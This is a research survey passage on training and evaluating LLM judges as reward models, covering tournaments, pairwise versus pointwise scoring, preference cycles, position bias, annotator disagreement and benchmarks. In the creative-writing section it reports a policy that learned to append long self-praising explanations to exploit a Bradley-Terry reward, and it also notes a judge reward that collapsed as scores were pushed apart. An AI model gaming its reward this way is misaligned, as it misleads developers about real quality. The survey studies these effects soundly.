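Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to plan journeys, using groups of eight responses, and measured how often other language models preferred its plans to a fixed set of reference plans. The policy won 16.4% of the time before reinforcement learning. Its win rate rose to 27.8% with rewards from a single reference, 32.9% with all pairs, and 32.5% with the seeded knockout, which used half as many comparisons as all pairs.

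A judge could avoid the conversion by scoring each response separately, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that such scores bunch together as the policy improves. Suppose four plans get 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as if the scores had been 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If the judge's scores vary by 0.02 from one run to the next, the policy is mostly learning from noise. In their main experiment, training on separate scores left the win rate at 16.4%, while the seeded knockout raised it to 41.8%. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the tournament's judge also read the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge read only the final plan. Ranking doesn't remove the noise either, because a knockout still gives four equally good plans different rewards between 0 and 1, depending on which verdicts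 the judge happens to give.

### What the conversion loses

Suppose instead that the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. If the judge compares every pair, the first three poems win two comparisons each and get the same reward, so the rewards don't show the cycle. In a knockout, the draw decides the winner, because whichever of the three meets D in the first round goes on to win.

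Wang, Zhu and colleagues remove cycles deliberately. They ask the judge about each pair several times and look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. If the judge favours A over B by 5 votes to 0, B over C by 4 to 1 and C over A by 3 to 2, their method drops the narrowest result and ranks them A, B, C. A then gets a higher reward than C, although the judge preferred C. This is reasonable if the 3–2 result was a mistake, but the method would also remove a real cycle. Compared with using probabilities as rewards, their approach raised the policy's win rate from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, another benchmark where a language model compares responses. These gains show that rankings make better rewards than the judge's probabilities, but they don't show whether removing cycles helps.

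The win rate over all pairs is the Borda count within the group, so it ranks the poems as a Bradley-Terry model would, even though nobody trained one. Unlike a fixed reward, it depends on the policy's other outputs, as in Swamy and colleagues' self-play method. The win rate hides the cycle in any one group, but the cycle can still affect the policy over repeated training.

Some training methods, such as DPO, use pairwise verdicts directly instead of converting them into rewards. Developers can sample two responses from the current policy, have the judge pick the better one and train on that preference. But DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption that one number per response explains all the verdicts, and the judge's verdicts may not fit that assumption.

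### Pointwise judges trained on pairs

A judge that scores each response alone needs only 100 runs for 100 responses, but training one usually requires human scores, which are scarcer than comparisons. IRPM, the method of Song and colleagues, trains it on comparisons instead. For each pair in the dataset, the judge writes several critiques of the chosen response, each ending in a score, and several of the rejected response. Because the scores vary, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes an average over all combinations:

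P(chosen beats rejected) = average of sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Training collapsed when Song and colleagues used this probability as the judge's reward. The judge could always increase its reward by moving the scores further apart, even once they were in the right order, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation kept this incentive strong. A simple threshold worked better. A critique of the chosen response gets +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the chosen response's average.

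Suppose four critiques give the chosen poem scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and four give the rejected poem 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 6.5 and 5.5. The critique that gave the chosen poem a 5 gets a reward of −1 because its score is below the rejected poem's average. The critique that gave the rejected poem a 7 also gets −1 because its score is above the chosen poem's average. The other six get +1. If annotators called the chosen poem much better, the method requires a margin of 1 point, so the two critiques that gave a 6 also get −1.

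Song and colleagues compared four ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 comparisons:

| Training method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

IRPM nearly matches the pairwise judge on average. The critiques help, since an 8-billion-parameter version that wrote only scores was 2.4 points less accurate. Running IRPM eight times and averaging the scores raised its accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of J1, the best pairwise judge in the comparison. Much of that gain came from breaking ties, which fell from 8.2% of comparisons to 0.47%.

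IRPM also required fewer judge runs during policy training. With eight responses per prompt, it needed 8 runs, while RRM, a pairwise judge that compared each response with four others, needed 32. A policy trained with IRPM improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and to 56.6% when the judge scored each response four times. Exam questions have right answers, so these gains are only weak evidence that IRPM would help on matters of taste.

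Jian and colleagues developed PaTaRM (2026) at the same time as IRPM, also to train a pointwise judge on comparisons. Song and colleagues say PaTaRM mainly addresses the mismatch between training on pairs and scoring responses individually, while IRPM mainly addresses the amount of computation pairwise judging requires. The two methods perform similarly. With 8 billion parameters, PaTaRM scores 78.7% on RM-Bench and 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 77.9% and 85.7% for IRPM. With 14 billion, both score 80.3% on RM-Bench, while PaTaRM scores 87.2% on RewardBench and IRPM scores 86.3%.

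### Preferences as checkable answers

Think-J earns a point for matching a human label just as a model earns a point for working out that 17 × 24 is 408. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, argue that this is a mismatch, because a label records how two responses compared and not whether an answer is correct. The problem is easiest to see when people disagree. Suppose 73% of annotators choose poem A, and the judge picks A with probability p. Its average reward is:

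0.73 × p + 0.27 × (1 − p) = 0.27 + 0.46 × p

If 73% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and a judge earns a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen annotator's label and 0 otherwise, then a judge that picks A with probability p has an expected reward of 0.73p + 0.27(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so the judge learns to pick A every time, and its verdicts don't show that annotators disagreed. An ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss instead learns the proportion of annotators who prefer each response, because the expected loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.73.

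Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) restores the older objective. The judge reads one response, writes its thoughts, and then answers a follow-up question about whether the response is good. The probability of "Yes" serves as the response's strength in the original form of the Bradley-Terry model, where a competitor's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Different thoughts lead to different probabilities, so BTPO averages the probabilities over several thoughts. If four thoughts about poem A give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four about poem B give 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the strengths are 0.75 and 0.25, and A should win 75% of the time.

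Training then makes "Yes" more likely for the chosen poem and less likely for the rejected one. It also adjusts the thoughts, in proportion to how strongly each supported "Yes". For A, the thought that gave 0.9 gets 30% of the weight and the one that gave 0.6 gets 20%. Training multiplies the whole update by the probability the judge gave to the other outcome, which is 0.25 if the annotator chose A and 0.75 if the annotator chose B. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training contains the same factor. This factor shrinks the updates as the judge becomes confident, which may be why BTPO avoids the runaway scores that Song and colleagues saw.

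Feng, He and colleagues tested how much this factor matters with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasoning | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| BTPO without the factor | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BTPO scored 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4% on the three tasks, while a pairwise judge rewarded for matching labels scored 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7%.

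These results are hard to reconcile with those of Think-J and Song and colleagues, whose label-matching judges beat Bradley-Terry. One difference is that Feng, He and colleagues skipped the first stage, in which the judge imitates good reasoning. But they also tested RM-R1, a published judge that had been through that stage, and it did no better, even after further training on their data. The base model may explain the conflict, since Song and colleagues started from a much larger one that could already reason well. The evidence for BTPO is strongest in mathematics, where the preferences have right answers. The theory predicts the clearest benefit in how well a judge's probabilities match the way people split, but all three studies measure accuracy, which can't show this.

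IRPM and BTPO both end with one number per response, so neither can represent a cycle.

### Judges for creative writing

Pairwise judges suit stories and poems, since no program can check them. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge for Chinese writing. It writes criteria for the request, criticises two responses and gives each a score out of 10. For its initial training, they collected reasoning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favoured the first response about 60% of the time. They kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000.

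In training, the writing model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and one is picked at random as the reference. Each of the others earns +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. If the reference is so good or so bad that nearly every response gets the same reward, the prompt is discarded. Because the reference always comes from the model's current responses, the standard rises as the model improves.

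The pairwise judge was less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model, which had learned from far more data. On a test set of creative writing, the judge matched the human label 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the Bradley-Terry model. But training with the judge produced the better writing model. Starting from a model with no instruction training, it raised the score on an in-house test from 1.23 to 3.84, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 2.83. The model trained with Bradley-Terry rewards learned to append long explanations of how well its text met the request, and some of its responses turned into gibberish. Its explanations averaged 417 in length, compared with 58 for the model trained with the judge.

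The scores on the in-house test came from another reward model, although Jia and colleagues report that its scores closely matched human judgments. They also ran a human evaluation on 166 requests, with writers that had started from a model already trained on good examples. People preferred the writer trained with the pairwise judge on 28 requests and the one trained with Bradley-Terry on 18, and rated them equal on the other 120. Chance could easily explain this gap. The pairwise judge may therefore matter most when the writer starts out weak and has more room to exploit a flawed reward. The two writers also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not be the only cause of any difference between them.

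Later projects differ on whether the judge should compare responses or score each one separately. *UniCreative* (2026) keeps the pairwise judge, with criteria for each request, arguing that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a comparison. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, has a leading language model score each story on a detailed rubric, with evidence from the text. It criticises trained reward models for reducing the quality of writing to one number, but its own training also combines the rubric into a single reward. ArenaRL's seeded knockout also did well on writing, averaging 80.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 73.6 for separate scores from the same judge.

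Reasoning is less clearly useful in a judge of stories. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained pairwise judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before choosing, and others only named the winner. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models through DPO, those that only named the winner produced the better model in seven of eight matched settings. In the main setting, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other peaked at 961.

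These ratings came from a larger judge that also picked winners without reasoning, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, as the reasoning judges earned rewards for matching labels, while the others learned to predict the label directly, which preserves information about how labels split. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, so the cause may be the mismatch that Feng, He and colleagues describe.

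### Right verdict, wrong reason

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one, but its explanation is that both are factually correct and the winner is better organised. The human annotator had rejected the other answer because it contained historical errors. Rewarding only the verdict reinforces the judge's reasoning as much as it would reinforce the annotator's.

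Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. When the verdict was correct, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because it is hard to reach the right number by accident.

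Their remedy is to reward the critique as well. A language model extracts the main points from the judge's critique and from the annotator's, and measures the overlap with the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's points that the annotator also made, and recall is the share of the annotator's points that the judge found. If the annotator made two points and the judge made three, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.4 when they have one point in common and 0.8 when they have two. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. It gets nothing for a wrong verdict, whatever its critique. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini identified the sound ones 86% of the time with this method, but only 49% of the time when they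 asked it whether a critique was correct.

Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues train another model to predict the bonus for data without them. They keep updating this model as the judge's writing changes, because it otherwise becomes less accurate.

The resulting judge with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for RM-R1 at the same size and 74.6% for GPT-5. With 7 billion parameters, the bonus for critiques raised the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but this doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The effect on policies was larger. The researchers trained one policy with the new judge and another with a judge that had learned only from verdicts, using a double-elimination tournament to turn verdicts into rewards. Four language models compared the two policies' responses and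 preferred those from the policy trained with the new judge in 52% of cases and the other policy's in 39%, although the new judge's policy wrote shorter responses.

The method works best when a preference has one main reason, such as a factual error. One reader may prefer a goldfish poem for its rhymes, and another may prefer it for its joke about fish memory. If the annotator mentioned only the rhymes, a judge that praises the joke gets no bonus, and the researchers would count its critique as flawed. Some of the 26% to 44% may therefore be legitimate differences of opinion. If developers collected critiques from several annotators for each pair, they could reward a judge for matching any of them.

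## Whether judges are consistent, and what they do when people disagree

A pairwise judge whose verdicts form a cycle may have learned a real pattern in human preferences, or it may just be bad at telling the responses apart. A developer would want to keep the cycle in the first case and remove it in the second.

### Cycles among close responses

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 models' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. Their first measure of inconsistency is the share of prompts on which a judge's preferences among three models' responses form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, however slight those preferences are. Their second measure uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict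 each of the three preference probabilities from the other two, then calculates how far the prediction is from the judge's actual probability. It can therefore detect inconsistent probabilities even when the preferences don't form a cycle.

GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models were close in quality:

| Models compared | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
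| A well ahead of B, B and C close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A and B close, B well ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The second measure also rose for GPT-4-Turbo, from 0.11 when the gaps between models were clear to 0.14 when the models were close, and stayed at about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on which response came first.

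This position bias also explains some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of one order picked at random, reduced cycles by 17% to 44%. But some remained even on prompts where the order changed no verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles.

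Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges are inconsistent because their criteria shift between comparisons. They had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. Verdicts that depended on the order of the answers fell by 16%, and a broader measure of contradictions fell by 11%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but not most of it.

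### Newer judges

The same study tests 13 models as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from one model, as they would when a judge compares samples from a policy in training. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat's on 14% and 44%.

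Feng and colleagues also count how many of a judge's 30 verdicts per question (15 pairs, each in two orders) would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.1 changes per hard question, mostly because its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Each pair with an order-dependent verdict needs at least one change, and 25% of the 15 pairs had one, which accounts for about 3.8 changes. Contradictions between different pairs, such as cycles, account for only about 0.3.

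*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and four small open models. The judges compared 200 school texts on readability and 200 student essays on quality. With order-dependent verdicts treated as ties, the rate of full cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) rounded to 0.0% for every judge on both datasets. The usual inconsistency was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C, which happened in 4% to 29% of triples. A judge with a perfectly consistent ranking would produce the same pattern if it couldn't perceive small differences, as in Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

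But these criteria are narrow, and cycles are more common in some other tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when they judge long answers to questions.

Position bias also persists. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested two Qwen3.6 models and a Gemma 4 model on pairs from MultiPref. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. The output format also mattered. When one judge answered with a bare digit instead of a structured record, it gave the same answer on only 47% of pairs.

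### Errors or preferences

Questions with a correct answer can help tell errors from preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to choose between pairs of items. Two tasks were matters of judgement (which joke is funnier, and whom a runaway car should hit), and two were factual (which city is bigger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than chance would explain, so no single reward with independent noise could account for them. The violations persisted when the researchers fixed the wording and the order.

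Assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings often predicted its new choices better than assuming a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, these rankings might represent different moral views, but differences between rankings of city size can only be mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Errors alone can therefore make a model inconsistent in a structured, repeatable way.

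A consistent judge can also fail to reflect disagreement among people. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking explained all of Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas. It resembled the ranking behind 59% of human choices, which protects children and pregnant women. Another 26% of human choices came from a ranking that protects doctors and executives, but this ranking did not appear in the model's choices.

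There is little evidence that judges learn their cycles from people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that models' moral decisions often fit no single ordering, whereas earlier research found human moral judgements to be transitive. For ordinary responses, the evidence is weaker. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge answers to 50 of their questions. When the answers in a hard pair were shown in both orders, the verdicts were inconsistent 33% of the time. But different students judged the two orders, so this figure combines disagreement between people with inconsistency within one person.

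Most of the cycles in these studies look like errors on close comparisons. That doesn't rule out real cycles, but finding them would require people and judges to compare the same sets of responses many times.

### Tournaments and filters

Developers who only want to rank models can average over the cycles. AlpacaEval compares every model with one fixed baseline, and Xu and colleagues found that only 20% of models kept the same rank whichever of the 20 models was the baseline. They propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. With an adjustment for response length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. Another version matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, so placing a model in a ranking of 20 takes 5 match-ups instead of 19.

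Another approach is to remove the cycles from a judge's training data. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts from a large judge, Qwen2.5-Max, to train a smaller one. For each question, they drew an arrow from the loser of each comparison to the winner, or a two-way arrow if the verdict depended on the order in which the judge saw the responses. They then found groups in which the arrows lead from every response to every other. Within each group, they ranked the responses by number of wins and deleted the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

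Such groups contained 64.3% of responses for a judge trained on all the data and 50.5% for one trained on the filtered data. These figures look far worse than those of Xu and colleagues because a single verdict can put many responses in a group. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, all seven count as part of a group, though only 5 of the 35 possible triples are cycles.

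Agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6%. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) likewise found that repairing cycles in rankings of summaries didn't reliably bring them closer to human rankings. When their four judges compared summaries on coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, so there was little to repair.

The filter would delete real cycles along with mistakes. If most readers prefer poem A to B, B to C and C to A, each poem has one win, so the method treats all three pairs as ties and deletes every verdict that isn't a tie. The new judge's training data then doesn't contain the cycle. This does little harm if cycles are mostly errors, but a developer who chose a pairwise judge because it can represent cycles would be training that ability out of it.

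### Side by side or one at a time

Comparing two responses can also draw a judge's attention to superficial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* recorded which of two responses four open models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite changed the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared responses side by side, but in 9% when they scored each response separately.

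Separate scores may be robust partly because they are coarse. In a second test, the researchers used pairs of equally good responses and told the judges to consider only whether each response followed formatting instructions. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. The equal scores were correct in this test, but a judge that gives most responses the same score will also miss small differences that matter, as in the ArenaRL experiments.

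Whether a judge scores responses separately or compares them in pairs matters most when the responses are close in quality. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts on 69% of easy pairs but only 33% of hard ones. A developer could reasonably use separate scores to guard against flattery and padding, and keep pairwise comparison for responses with similar scores.

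### Verdicts on split pairs

When people disagree about two responses, a judge that names a winner takes a side. Zhang and colleagues, who classified the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, measured how often a judge did this, using the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark:

| Annotators' preferences | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
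| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Agree on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The judge was about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, except for a modest drop on HelpSteer2 that disappeared when annotators on both sides had strong preferences. It declared more ties when annotators agreed that two responses were tied, so its verdicts reflected similarity between responses but not disagreement among annotators.

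On split pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it favoured those that recommended professional help and marked down those that plainly stated an inability to comply. For ambiguous requests, it gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.5 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9.

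Zhang and colleagues see this as unfair to models with a consistent policy of refusing or asking. The objection is strongest when annotators split evenly. Zhang and colleagues also count three-to-one splits as diverging pairs, and on those some of the judge's choices may match the majority. Either way, a policy trained on these verdicts would learn to comply when some people think it shouldn't.

A judge's reported accuracy also depends partly on who labeled the data. Each MultiPref pair has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts, and Jha found that the two experts disagreed on half the pairs. Even when both members of each group agreed, the groups chose opposite winners 9% of the time. All three of Jha's judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

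A judge can be less decisive than an annotator when it is able to express uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "unknown" or "hard to say". For most models, the most common disagreement was giving one of these answers when the annotator had picked a side.

Polling several judges is not a safe substitute for polling people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three judges agreed with one another on the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

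### Predicting the share on each side

A judge could instead estimate what share of people would prefer each response. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train one to do this in two ways. If each pair has labels from several annotators, the judge learns to write out the share who chose A. If each pair has only one label, reinforcement learning uses this reward instead of one for matching the label:

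reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability that A wins, and y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose 73% of annotators choose A. A judge earns an average reward of 0.73 if it states 100%, 0.75 if it states 50%, and 0.80 if it states 73%, which is the highest possible average.

Li and colleagues compared the methods by the mean squared error of the predicted shares:

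| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, states a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Untrained judge's verdict probabilities, rescaled with one fitted number | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

With the same number of labels, labeling more pairs worked better than collecting more labels per pair, although the two training methods also differed. Rescaling does surprisingly well given how little work it takes. Even the lowest squared error, 0.076, corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and chance variation among ten labels can explain at most a third of that squared error.

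The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a distribution of preferences, but not that it has learned the distribution of human preferences. The judge outputs a general preference probability, which could in principle represent cyclic preferences and serve as the payoff in Nash learning.

### Reasoning and disagreement

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges that reason at length better account for differing points of view. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, whose long reasoning comes from training on checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each model had to predict what share of annotators would give a particular label, using data on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness ratings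 in HelpSteer2.

On items that strongly divided annotators, the R1 models made the better prediction in only 18% of matched comparisons. Forcing longer reasoning didn't reliably help. But prompting the ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions on these items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the R1 models usually relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while those from the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on questions with one right answer may encourage that assumption.

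Neither kind of model did well in absolute terms. On the most divisive HelpSteer2 pairs, the average error was 27 percentage points for chat models without reasoning, 20 for chat models with reasoning, and 24 for the R1 models. Annotators split no more unevenly than two to one on these pairs, so a model that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points. On a random sample of pairs, predicted and actual disagreement were weakly correlated, at 0.14 to 0.18 on average.

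These models date from early 2025 or before, but later work on other tasks is consistent with these results. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar gap for emotions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average agreement between 13 models and a person whose labels they hadn't seen was 0.89 on clear texts but 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A judge's single verdict is therefore least useful for predicting another person's answer when people disagree, and asking the judge how divided people are doesn't yet make up for this.

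## How preference models are tested on subjective tasks

Researchers mostly compare preference models by accuracy, the share of test pairs on which a model picks the labelled response. Suppose each label is one person's choice and people split 70 to 30 on a pair. No model can match more than 70% of the labels. A model that predicts the split reaches 70% by picking the majority's favourite, and so does a model that predicts everyone will choose that response.

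The highest accuracy a model can reach on a whole dataset depends on how annotators' disagreement is spread across the pairs. Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, cite an agreement rate between annotators of about 63% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. If annotators were equally divided on every pair, that rate would imply a split of about 75 to 25, and a perfect model would score about 75%. But annotators would also agree 63% of the time if they were unanimous on 26% of pairs and split 50 to 50 on the rest, and a perfect model would then score only 63%. A model with 63% accuracy could therefore be about 12 points below the ceiling or already at it.

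Labeling each pair by majority vote raises the highest accuracy a preference model can expect to reach, but it hides how much annotators disagree. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a single annotator picks that response 70% of the time, while the majority of a panel of three picks it 78% of the time.

### Scores that reward knowing the split

Two common measures use the model's stated probability as well as its choice. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that A wins and y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to test data. Lower is better for both. On a pair where 70% of people choose A, the expected results are:

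| Predicted probability for A | Accuracy | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 0.294 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% (guessing) | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The overconfident model ties for the best accuracy but does worse on the other two measures than a model that always answers 50%. For this pair, the Brier score equals 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², so no model can score below 0.21. With one vote per pair, researchers can tell which of two models has the better Brier score, but not how close either is to the best possible score.

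Fang and colleagues, who added quality anchors to the mean-and-variance model, report all three measures. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on the share of MultiPref annotators who chose each response, and another on majority labels. The majority-label model was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but less accurate on human votes from Chatbot Arena (57.1% against 59.3%), where its Brier score was also much worse (0.295 against 0.236). When they repeated this with HelpSteer3, both models matched about 60% of the votes, but their Brier scores of 0.267 and 0.285 were worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%.

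### What the main benchmarks contain

RewardBench 2 consists almost entirely of questions with a right answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, say they chose this kind of test partly because preference labels are subjective. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas:

| Area | Prompts | What makes a response valid |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently call it accurate |
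| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it follows a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | It has the right answer, which the researchers checked by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt and not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow |

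Outside the ties section, the model has to pick one valid response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The safety section deliberately leaves out some cases where users might disagree. The ties section comes closest to testing taste, because it penalises a model for strongly preferring "red" to "green". But it treats the correct answers as equally good, so it can't test whether a model accounts for people having different favourites.

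Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), tests human preference and correctness separately. The human-preference part uses 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena. The correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from exams and coding tests, with 32 automatically checked responses to each. The human-preference part doesn't measure taste alone, since 2,564 of its prompts involve mathematics. It has one vote per pair, and its accuracy figure leaves out ties. PPE also reports a Brier score, but for predictions about which of two language models is better overall, so the score is of little use for studying split opinions on a particular pair.

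In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024), every label reflects objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have since become far better at such questions, but apparently not at predicting people's votes. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs sampled from 17 datasets. Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% on JudgeBench pairs and 94.4% on RewardBench 2 pairs, but only 59.0% on Arena-Expert, where the labels are people's votes. Some of that gap must come from the limit that disagreement between people places on accuracy, but measuring how much would take more than one vote per pair.

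### Writing with the errors taken out

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark intended to test taste alone. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and a filter removed those with factual errors, bad grammar or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of responses entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

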